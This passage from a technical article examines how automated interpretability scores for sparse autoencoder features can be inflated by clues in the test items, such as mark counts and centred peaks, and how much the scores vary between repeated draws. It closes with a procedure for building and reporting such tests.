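Suppose every activating example contains "ripe cherries", with an activation of 1 on "ripe" and 8 on "cherries". The threshold is 2.4, so only "cherries" gets a mark. But two tokens are active, so $n$ is 2 and every silent example gets two marks. Anyone who notices this can sort the items by counting marks, without knowing that the feature relates to fruit. In one of the stored runs, every activating example likewise has one mark and every silent example has two, so counting marks gets all 25 items right.

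Across the GPT-2 runs, silent examples carry 3.6 marks on average and activating ones 1.9. Chen's count rule answers "yes" unless an item has exactly $n$ marks. It is always right about silent examples, and wrong only about the 6% or so of activating examples that happen to have $n$ marks too. Its balanced accuracy is higher than that of the language models that Neuronpedia used as scorers:

| Stored runs | Marks, silent examples | Marks, activating examples | Count rule | Stored scorers |
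|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 1,001 runs | 3.6 | 1.9 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 27 runs | 19.9 | 9.2 | 0.981 | 0.794 |

According to Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page, silent examples in this test have random tokens highlighted "with the same proportion of activating contexts". The rebuilt highlights do not match that description.

The number of marks can give away the answer even when correctly and wrongly marked examples have the same average. In the 2024 version of fuzzing, EleutherAI gave each wrongly marked example the average number of marks found in the correctly marked ones. If 60% of the correctly marked examples have one mark, 20% have two and 20% have five, the average is two, so every wrongly marked example gets two. A rule that answers "no" to examples with two marks and "yes" to the rest is then right about all the wrongly marked examples and 80% of the correctly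 marked ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.90.

More generally, let $P_+(k)$ be the share of activating examples with $k$ marks and $P_-(k)$ the share of silent ones. The best rule that uses only the number of marks has a balanced accuracy of

$$
\frac12\left(1+\frac12\sum_k |P_+(k)-P_-(k)|\right).
$$

This falls to 0.5, the result of guessing, only when the two distributions are identical. The same formula applies to the positions of the marks.

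### How Chen rebuilt the marks

The stored runs contain the scorers' answers but not the marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the stored activations and the public code. Neuronpedia runs a modified copy of an older EleutherAI library. Chen ran that code on all 2,030 stored runs, replacing the call to the language model with a dummy that recorded the prompt. The marks matched the reconstruction on all 50,699 items.

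The order of the stored items is a further check, because it depends on the random seed and on $n$. The code reproduced this order for every run, but for only 18% of runs when Chen changed $n$ by one. The order can't confirm the 30% threshold, which involves no randomness, so the code is the only evidence for it. Nobody outside Neuronpedia can tell exactly which version it used.

The count rule also needs $n$, which comes from the activations and does not appear in the items. Chen therefore tried three rules that need only the marks. The first answers "yes" if an item's number of marks differs from the most common number in its run. It scored 0.173 on the GPT-2 runs, far worse than guessing, probably because the most common number usually belongs to the activating examples, which outnumber the silent ones by four to one. The fewer-marks rule answers "yes" if an item has fewer marks than the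 most heavily marked item in its run, and the single-stretch rule answers "yes" if an item's marks form one unbroken stretch. These two scored 0.905 and 0.924. Chen had devised them after seeing the data, so he tested them more fairly on a further 500 features, where they scored 0.902 and 0.913 against 0.844 for the stored scorers. On the Gemma runs, the fewer-marks rule's lead over the scorers was too uncertain to show that it was better, and the single-stretch rule did worse than the scorers.

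### The strongest token is usually in the middle

Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 fragments around the strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth of the 17 tokens in 91.3% of the activating examples. A "simulator" that predicts 1 for the ninth token and 0 for every other token gets an average correlation of 0.732.

That score is unsurprising given how the fragments were cut. If a feature had the same activation on the middle token of all twenty activating examples and none anywhere else, always guessing the middle token would score 0.89, with errors only in the five examples where the feature is inactive. Scores for real features are lower because their activations vary in strength and spread to neighbouring tokens.

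The same practice creates a second clue for fuzzing. The marks on activating examples nearly always include the ninth token, while with the fixed seed, the marks on silent examples almost never do. A rule that answers "yes" when the ninth token is marked has a balanced accuracy of 0.979. It would still score 0.880 if the marks on silent examples were placed at random. Both position rules are nearly useless in the Gemma runs, which use 127-token fragments where the peak can be anywhere.

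### Whether the scorers used the clues

Even if a rule can use a clue to find the answer, a language model may not use it. In research on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, classifiers that saw only the second sentence did better than chance on standard test sets. This raised the suspicion that ordinary models were ignoring the first sentence too. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, edited the context so that the correct answer changed, and found that models trained on both sentences did use it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that some models do rely on such shortcuts, depending on the task and the data, so each kind of scorer needs to be tested separately.

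For fuzzing, Chen looked at the activating examples on which a rule gives the wrong answer. A scorer that relied on the number of marks should tend to reject the 613 activating examples with $n$ marks, but neither Gemini 2.0 Flash nor Llama 3.1 70B did. However, Gemini accepted activating examples with no mark in the centre 24 percentage points less often than other activating examples in the same run. For Llama the difference was 3.6 points, which could be due to chance.

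Gemini may therefore have used the position clue, but fragments with an off-centre peak may also be harder to judge. Llama had little trouble with the same items, so difficulty is less likely to be the full explanation. Only 295 activating examples, about 3% of the total, had an unmarked centre, and the comparison doesn't show how much the clue added to Gemini's score.

For a more direct test, Chen removed the clue by giving each silent example the marks of an activating example of the same length, and had models score both versions. The count and centre rules fell to 0.499 and 0.494, as expected. Llama's balanced accuracy was 0.861 with the original marks and changed by only −0.001 with the matched marks (95% interval −0.005 to 0.003). Gemini 2.0 Flash was no longer available, so Gemma 3 27B replaced it. Gemma scored 0.028 higher with the matched marks, so the original marks had not inflated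 its score either.

Llama rejected about 97% of the silent examples with either set of marks, which also rules out a subtler advantage from the extra marks. They could have made silent examples easier to reject, even for a scorer that reads the explanation carefully, because the prompt that Paulo and colleagues use counts an item as correct only if every marked token fits the explanation. If a random token seems to fit 20% of the time, two random tokens both seem to fit 4% of the time, and four all seem to fit only 0.16% of the time.

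Paulo and colleagues tested random explanations, which scored no better than guessing. This also suggests that scorers did not rely mainly on the marks, because if they had, wrong explanations should have scored well. However, those test items came from a different pipeline, so this is only indirect evidence about the Neuronpedia runs.

### Fragment length and centring

Simulation scores were lower on fragments cut at random positions, but the loss of centring may not explain the whole drop. Jev, the strongest simulator in Chen's tests, averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's stored fragments and 0.331 on the new ones, scoring lower on 44 of 49 features. The new fragments were also longer (64 tokens instead of 17), and half of them were random text, whereas the feature was inactive in only a fifth of the stored ones.

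To separate length from centring, Chen cut the same occurrences of 43 features in four ways:

| Position of the peak | 17 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.462 | 0.380 |
| Random | 0.471 | 0.385 |

Shorter fragments raised the score by 0.084 on average, while centring the peak lowered it by 0.006, so Jev does not seem to have benefited from the peak being in the middle. On the stored fragments, both Jev and Llama 3.1 8B scored well below the rule that always guesses the middle.

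The effect of length probably comes largely from false alarms. Suppose a simulator recognises 90% of active tokens and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and the test has twenty fragments with one active token each and five fragments with none. The simulator's correlation would be 0.85 with 17-token fragments and 0.69 with 64-token ones, because the longer fragments contain nearly four times as many tokens that it could wrongly flag. Scores from tests with different fragment lengths are therefore not comparable, even if neither test contains a position clue.

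A model trained on centred fragments is more likely to pick up the clue. The small scorer from the previous section, which Chen trained without explanations, reached 0.438 on such fragments. Always guessing the centre scored 0.716 on the same features, so the scorer had only partly learned the pattern.

### Whether the clues change the order of features

If a clue raised every score by the same amount, comparisons would still be valid. Chen therefore tested whether the position clue changes the ranking of 49 features, using Jev's scores and a preregistered decision rule. The clue would count as harmful if the ranking on the stored fragments was closer to the ranking produced by always guessing the centre than to the ranking on the new fragments.

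The stored ranking had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the centre-guessing scores and 0.73 with the scores on new fragments. The difference was −0.22, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.06, and no harm was reported.

This is weak evidence that the ranking is safe. The criterion is strict, because a clue could move many features up or down without becoming the main influence on the ranking. In Chen's trials on invented rankings, the test reported harm every time only if the clue had a weight of at least 0.7. Chen also planted a clue in real fragments by repeating the centre token. The test never reported harm in 200 draws, even when every feature had the clue. But the clue raised the scores without changing the ranking much, so the test had little to detect, and its ability to detect a real reordering remains unknown.

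The stored and new rankings differ by more than sampling error would suggest, since scores on two halves of the same set correlated at about 0.9. Length and the mixture of fragments could explain the difference just as well as centring.

Chen also examined a published comparison between SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, in which Paulo and colleagues reported a median fuzzing score of 0.76 for an SAE with 131,000 features and 0.73 for one with 16,000. On rebuilt items, the count rule scored 0.028 lower for the larger SAE, so a scorer that followed this clue would have narrowed the published gap. Matching the marks changed the gap by only 0.004 when Llama rescored the items. But Llama gave the smaller SAE a slightly higher score with both sets of marks, so the rescoring did not reproduce the published order.

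### Clues in current tools

EleutherAI's current library for writing and scoring explanations, delphi, no longer centres fragments by default. Only 2.8% of peaks fall on the position that its older layout would predict. But it always marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in a silent example, and that token has a mark in only 4.3% of activating ones. The table summarises what Chen found:

| Items | Clue in the marks (balanced accuracy of a rule) | Clue in the position (correlation from guessing one position) |
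|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 Small | Number of marks (0.969) | Centre token (0.732) |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma-2-2B | Number of marks (0.981) | None (0.003) |
| delphi, default | 25th token marked only if silent (0.978) | None (−0.003) |
| delphi, centred | Position of another mark (0.994) | 25th token (0.466) |
| SAEBench | No marks | 11th token in 180 of 200 fragments |

Delphi's `center_examples` setting is reversed, so turning it on gives fragments that are not centred. Chen rebuilt the delphi and SAEBench items from their code, so the figures describe the items and not any published scores. For fuzzing, the figures apply to delphi's default form, not the "active" form that EleutherAI has added, which puts the wrong marks on activating fragments.

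The centred fragments in SAEBench matter less because its test is detection. The scorer sees both kinds of fragment without marks and does not have to locate the activity. But *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), which uses this benchmark, describes the score as plain accuracy over 14 fragments. Plain accuracy rewards another rule that ignores the explanation, which is to always give the more common answer. If ten of the 14 fragments were silent, answering "no" every time would score 0.71, compared with 0.50 under balanced accuracy.

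### Building items without the clues

Chen's repairs can be applied in four steps, the first two when cutting fragments and recording activations.

1. **Cut each fragment at a random offset.** Draw the position of the peak uniformly, so that it is equally likely to be the first token, the last or any in between. Chen's first attempt chose only among the positions that the surrounding text allowed, and the peaks piled up near the two ends. One way to prevent this is to use only occurrences with enough text on both sides, although this leaves out features that are active mainly at the start of a document. A plot of the peak positions will show whether the cutting worked. In Chen's final set of 64-token fragments, guessing the centre scored 0.003, and the best single position, chosen afterwards, scored 0.015.

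2. **Keep the beginning-of-sequence token.** This is a special token that many language models receive before the text. When Chen recomputed activations for GPT-2 Small without it, the first real token received a median of 84% of all the SAE's activation. Such a recording is wrong, and it creates a new position clue, since always guessing the first token would do well. The median correlation with Neuronpedia's stored activations was 0.082 without the special token and 0.978 with it. The tester should include the token when running the model but, if the SAE was not trained on it, ignore the activation recorded there, as Paulo and colleagues did for Gemma.

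3. **Mark silent examples by the same law as activating ones.** The simplest method is to copy the complete set of marks from a randomly chosen activating example of the same length. This matches the number, spacing and positions of the marks together. If there are equal numbers of both kinds and each set of marks is reused exactly once, every rule that uses only the marks scores exactly 0.5. The text can still contain clues, for example if copied marks begin in the middle of a word more often than the original ones.

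4. **Print the best explanation-free rule beside each score.** For the GPT-2 runs, this would read "0.838 (best rule: 0.979)". Chen counts a score as evidence about the explanation only if it is higher than the best rule's score and a shuffled explanation's score is not. Jev met this standard on the new fragments when compared with rules that guess one position for every feature. Failing the standard doesn't prove that the scorer used a clue, but it means that the level of the score can't show that it used the explanation.

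Joining several stored fragments into a longer passage does not replace the first step. When Chen tried it, the peaks were still in the middle of each fragment, and guessing those four positions scored 0.496, about the same as Jev's 0.476.

The fourth step depends on thinking of the right rules. Chen found the best rule for delphi's centred items only after inspecting them, and a tester who had tried only the 25th token would have seen an accuracy of 0.491, which is close to chance. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts* (2025) proposes a more systematic way to find such clues in tests of visual understanding. In one of these benchmarks, more than half of the answers to counting questions are "2". Under the proposal, benchmark designers would train a model on the test questions without the images and see how many it can answer. For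 fuzzing, a tester could train a small classifier on the positions of the marks alone, using some features for training and others for testing. Any accuracy well above 0.5 would reveal a clue, even one that nobody had thought to look for.

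## Repeating the test and reporting the result

Even without such clues, a score depends on which fragments the tester draws. Suppose one feature's explanation fits 80% of its activating examples and another's fits 70%. If a tester checks each on ten activating examples drawn at random, the worse explanation will score higher about 22% of the time, and the two will tie another 18% of the time. The scorer makes no mistakes in this example, so these errors come from the draw alone. The tester can't see them in a single result and can only measure them by drawing again.

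### Changing one part of the test at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure. They used SAEs for two models, the small Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model. Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout, for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity (the measure from *FADE* described earlier). They changed four things:

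- The corpus was the Pile (the mixed text used to train the SAEs), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub.
- The draw was one of five random sets of ten fragments, taken from the 100 that activated the feature most strongly.
- The explainer was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- The wording was the original explanation or one of three paraphrases.

To measure agreement they used the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

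$$
\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.
$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance among repeated scores of the same feature. If three features score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 on one draw and 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 on the next, the ICC is 0.95. If the second draw gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 instead, the ICC is −1. The average is 0.5 on every draw, so comparing averages would not reveal the difference between the two cases. Van der Ben and colleagues follow the convention that an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one above 0.75 is good.

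Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia and then for Apertus:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

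For every score except fuzzing, changing the wording had the smallest effect. For simulation and detection, this held when GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases instead of Gemini Flash, with ICCs of 0.80 and 0.87 on Pythia. Drawing different test examples left almost no agreement between simulation scores.

Their other measure, top-k overlap, compares the highest-scoring features under two conditions. It is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either list. Dividing this by its chance value gives the "lift", which is 1 when the lists overlap as much as random lists would. For simulation, the top ten features on two draws had a lift of 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus. On Pythia, two lists of ten shared a feature in only about one comparison in three. A researcher who selects the ten best features for closer study would therefore get an almost entirely different ten from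 another draw. By contrast, with reworded explanations, about seven of the ten recurred on Pythia and nine on Apertus.

Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much of the variance in scores comes from each choice and how much from the SAE's design. In their main text, the draw accounts for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia and the design for less than 7%, but in their detailed results the figures are 50% and 2%. The detailed percentages for corpus, draw, explainer, wording and design add up to about 100, so they evidently leave out lasting differences between features. The draw was also the largest source of variance for purity, but the corpus was the largest for detection.

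### Why the draws disagreed so much

The average simulation scores suggest that more than sampling luck was involved:

| Draw | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.206 | 0.151 |
| 2 | 0.273 | 0.205 |
| 3 | 0.522 | 0.459 |
| 4 | 0.081 | 0.085 |
| 5 | −0.124 | −0.128 |

The five draws' average scores over the 239 Pythia features span about 0.65, and the draws come in the same order on two unrelated models. If each feature had its own independent draw, chance differences would largely cancel and the averages would differ by a few hundredths. Something must therefore have raised or lowered the scores of all features together. Perhaps the program used the same random seed for every feature, so that each draw picked fragments of the same ranks in the same order, and Gemini Flash tended to give higher numbers to fragments near one end of the list. This conjecture would be easy to check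 by giving each feature its own seed.

The common shift accounts for much of the variation in the paper's most striking example, Pythia feature 2208. All five draws led to nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute these differences to the test fragments, yet four of the five scores are within 0.09 of the average for all features on the same draw.

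Removing the shift still wouldn't make the scores reliable. Based on the published averages and spreads, the ICC for simulation would rise only to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. A shift common to all features cannot change the top-ten lists, and those lists agreed no better than chance.

The simulation test itself may cause some of the remaining disagreement. The main text describes simulation as predicting an activation at every token, but with the prompt in the appendix, the simulator gives each text a single number from 0 to 10. If van der Ben and colleagues used this prompt, each score is a correlation over a small number of texts. With ten texts and no true relation, the correlation would have a standard deviation of about 0.33 by chance alone. The features' scores on a single draw had standard deviations between 0.21 and 0.35. The near-zero agreement may therefore not hold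 for token-level simulation, in which each text supplies dozens of predictions.

The detection test was also small. With ten activating and ten silent fragments, one changed answer moves the score by 0.05, about as much as the standard deviation between features in the draw experiment. An ICC will be low when features score so similarly and the test is this coarse. Fuzzing scores averaged only 0.52 to 0.54 across the draws, barely better than guessing, whereas Paulo and colleagues reported medians of about 0.76 with their own pipeline. Van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on fuzzing alone, but this advice may apply mainly to their version of it.

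Each draw also changed the explanation, because the explainer wrote a new one from the new fragments. But the fragments used for scoring seem the more likely cause of the disagreement. Explanations from different draws had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 on Pythia, and the simulation scores of reworded explanations agreed well when the test fragments stayed the same. Checking that repeated explanations are similar therefore doesn't replace repeating the test.

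The study is also limited to one scorer, one layer of each model and between 100 and 267 features per condition. It did not test every combination of choices, so the variance shares are approximate, as van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge. Because all draws came from the 100 strongest fragments, the study shows little about how scores vary on weaker activations.

### A different draw and a different corpus

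Any difference between two random draws from the same corpus is error, because both estimate the same quantity, but the true value can differ between corpora. Pythia feature 7223, for example, got explanations about bacteria and diseases on ordinary text and about computer viruses on code, with simulation scores of at least 0.69 on all four corpora. Both explanations may be right for the text they describe, which a single score averaged over the two kinds of text would hide.

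A difference in scores between corpora can also come from chance in which examples were sampled. Feature 3070 scored 0.81 on the Pile, with an explanation about products, services and technical processes, and 0.44 on Wikipedia, with an explanation about disclosures and directives. The feature may behave differently in encyclopedia articles, or the ten Wikipedia fragments may have been unrepresentative.

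A tester can separate these possibilities by taking several draws from each corpus and scoring the same explanation on each draw. Suppose three draws from one corpus score 0.62, 0.58 and 0.60, and three from another score 0.41, 0.44 and 0.38. The gap between the corpora is much larger than the differences within them, so it probably reflects the feature. If the scores are instead 0.85, 0.35 and 0.60 on the first corpus and 0.70, 0.20 and 0.33 on the second, the averages stay the same, but the draws vary too much to support any conclusion.

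When van der Ben and colleagues changed the corpus, the set of fragments and the explanation changed too. They point out that agreement was poor even between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text, so specialised features are unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

The corpus also determines which features a tester can score. Of the Pythia features, 258 were active at least once in the Pile sample and 215 in the Wikipedia sample, but only 190 were active in all four corpora. A comparison of corpora should use only the features that are active in all of them, since otherwise the averages cover different sets of features.

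### Comparing SAEs

Researchers often compare two SAEs by their average score over many features. This average can be reliable even when the individual scores are not. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the automated interpretability test from SAEBench five times on the same SAE, with 1,000 randomly chosen features each time. The average was 0.839, with a standard deviation of only 0.004 between runs.

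The large number of features explains this stability. In a test with 14 fragments and an accuracy of 84%, a single feature's score has a standard deviation of about 0.10 from chance alone. Averaging over 1,000 features reduces this to about 0.003. Averaging does not reduce errors that affect every feature together, such as the shifts between draws in the study by van der Ben and colleagues.

Chanin also calculates how far apart two SAEs must be before a difference is reliable. If each has $S$ runs and the standard deviation between runs is $s$, the threshold at 95% confidence is

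$$
t\,s\sqrt{\frac{2}{S}},
$$

where $t$ is a multiplier from the t-distribution that allows for the uncertainty in $s$. For one run of each SAE, with $s$ estimated from the five earlier runs, $t$ is 2.78 and the threshold is about 0.016. With three runs of each, the formula gives about 0.009, and with five, about 0.006. (Chanin's text rounds the last two to lower values than the formula gives.)

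Passing this threshold shows that two particular SAEs score differently, but not that one design is better, because training the same design again produces a different SAE. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, which nests smaller SAEs inside the full one, three times each. The choice of variant accounted for 16% of the variance in the automated interpretability score, differences between training runs for 11%, and changes from one point in training to another for 72%. The best variant was not the same in all three sets of training runs. Someone comparing similar designs therefore needs to repeat the training as well as the scoring.

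The comparison of designs by van der Ben and colleagues is also inconclusive. On Pythia, a standard SAE averaged 0.756 on simulation and a Matryoshka SAE averaged 0.602. On Apertus, the Matryoshka SAE had the highest average of the three designs. The gap of 0.15 on Pythia is small compared with the range of 0.65 between draws. If researchers use the same seeds for every SAE, a shift common to all the SAEs will cancel out, but it will not cancel when a reader compares scores from two papers.

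Even a reliable difference in score may reflect only part of what makes an SAE good. When Chanin shuffled the directions among the features, the SAE could no longer rebuild the model's activity properly, but its automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790 because the test uses only the feature activations. An SAE with random weights, adjusted to have about as many active features, scored 0.694, close to the 0.71 that a scorer can get on SAEBench's usual test by always answering "none".

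In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead randomised the language model. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights, then trained new SAEs on the resulting activity. Llama 3.1 70B explained and scored 100 features of each SAE. For the largest model, Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The results differed more for smaller models. In a control that gave each token a new random input vector every time it occurred, scores were close to chance.

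Many features of the randomised models were active on only one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, which Heap and colleagues take as a sign that these features are more abstract. They suggest that text has a sparse structure that random networks preserve or amplify, but they leave the cause open. They do not attribute the result to the choice of test examples, and better examples might not remove it. If a feature is active on every "cherries" and nothing else, "the word cherries" is a correct explanation and should pass any fair test, even if the language model has learned nothing. A high score is evidence that the explanation fits the feature. To show that the feature results from training, a researcher also needs to score features from a randomised model, as Heap and colleagues recommend.

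### A procedure for producing a score

The following procedure is for detection, where the counts are easiest to interpret. Its sample sizes are a reasonable minimum for publishing scores of individual features.

1. **State the purpose.** Decide whether the explanation has to fit only the strong activations, the whole range of activation, or all text that matches it, as a detector would require. This determines which fragments and which measure to use.

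2. **Choose and divide the corpus.** Use text similar to the text on which people will apply the explanation. Take the fragments for the explainer and the scorer from different documents, and record the share of fragments on which each unit is active.

3. **Draw separate groups of test fragments.** For a claim about the whole range, draw 20 activating fragments, two from each tenth of the range, along with 20 random silent ones and 10 near-misses. Report coverage and the specificity on each silent group. If a single figure for ordinary text is necessary, weight each group by its share of the corpus. To claim that the unit works as a detector, also collect text that fits the explanation and count how often the unit is active.

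4. **Repeat the draw five times.** Keep the explanation fixed, use new fragments each time, and give every unit its own random seed. The pooled 100 activating fragments estimate coverage to within about 0.1. At the prices Paulo and colleagues estimated, all 250 judgements cost about 1.5 cents per unit. For a rare unit, the corpus may have to be very large, and if there are still too few activating fragments, report how many there were.

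5. **Compare the variation with what chance would produce.** If the coverage is 0.8, draws of 20 activating fragments should have a standard deviation of about 0.09. A much larger spread, or a shift in the average of all units, suggests a fault in the procedure. Five draws still give only a rough estimate of the spread: by Chanin's calculation, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one.

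6. **Run the controls.** Score the same fragments with another unit's explanation and with the best explanation-free rule. Have a second scorer judge at least part of the sample. To see how much the explainer matters, have it write several explanations from different examples and score them all on the same test fragments. For claims about what a model has learned, add features from a randomised model.

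7. **Report enough for someone else to repeat the test.** The checklist from van der Ben and colleagues asks for the corpus, the number of activating examples and how they were selected, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. A tester should add the scorer, its prompt, the choice of silent examples and the number of units or replies left out.

Van der Ben and colleagues also propose a stability check that scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the top-k lift is at least 2. The lift threshold is very low for short lists. With 250 features, two lists of ten reach a lift of 2 by sharing fewer than one feature on average. Reporting how many of the ten recur is clearer. The ICC also depends on how much the chosen features differ, so it should appear with the standard deviation of repeated scores for a single feature.

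### Questions to ask about a published score

1. What does the score measure, and what would a scorer get by guessing or always giving the same answer?
2. Which corpus did the researchers use, and did they test the explanation on different text from the text they used to write it?
3. How many test fragments activated the unit, and how strong were the activations?
4. How did the researchers choose the silent fragments, and did they include near-misses?
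5. What did they do about rarely active units and unusable replies from the scorer?
6. Which models wrote and scored the explanations, and how did the scorer do with the wrong explanation?
7. How many independent draws did they make, and how much did the scores vary?
8. If they compared SAEs, how many features and training runs did each average include?
9. Does their conclusion concern the activity they tested, or something broader?

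*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* is a useful example because it describes its test in detail. The study trained 90 SAEs on three language models and tested whether those with higher interpretability scores were also better for steering, which means changing a model's output by amplifying a feature. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.30, a weak positive link.

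For each feature, the scorer judged 14 fragments of 21 tokens, all different from the 15 used to write the explanation. Two were among the fragments that activated the feature most strongly, two came from a draw that favoured stronger activations, and ten were random. Because only four fragments were chosen for their activity, the test measures coverage coarsely and gives extra weight to strong activations. The fragments where the feature is inactive come from random text, so a broad explanation like "the word stop" will usually pass. Always answering "none" scores 0.71, so an SAE that scores 0.80 is less than a third of the way from that baseline to a perfect score.

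Each SAE's score is an average over 100 features, and the protocol describes only one draw of fragments per feature. If the scores vary as much as in Chanin's tests, an average over 100 features has a standard deviation of about 0.013, so two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.05 for a single comparison to be reliable. All 90 SAEs went through the same test, which makes comparisons among them fairer than comparisons between papers. Random errors in either score tend to weaken a correlation, so the true correlation with steering may be stronger than 0.30. Scoring the 90 SAEs again with new features and new fragments would show how much of their ranking is repeatable. The new scores would still measure how well explanations separate mostly strong activations from random text, and a test with weaker activations and near-misses could rank the SAEs differently.
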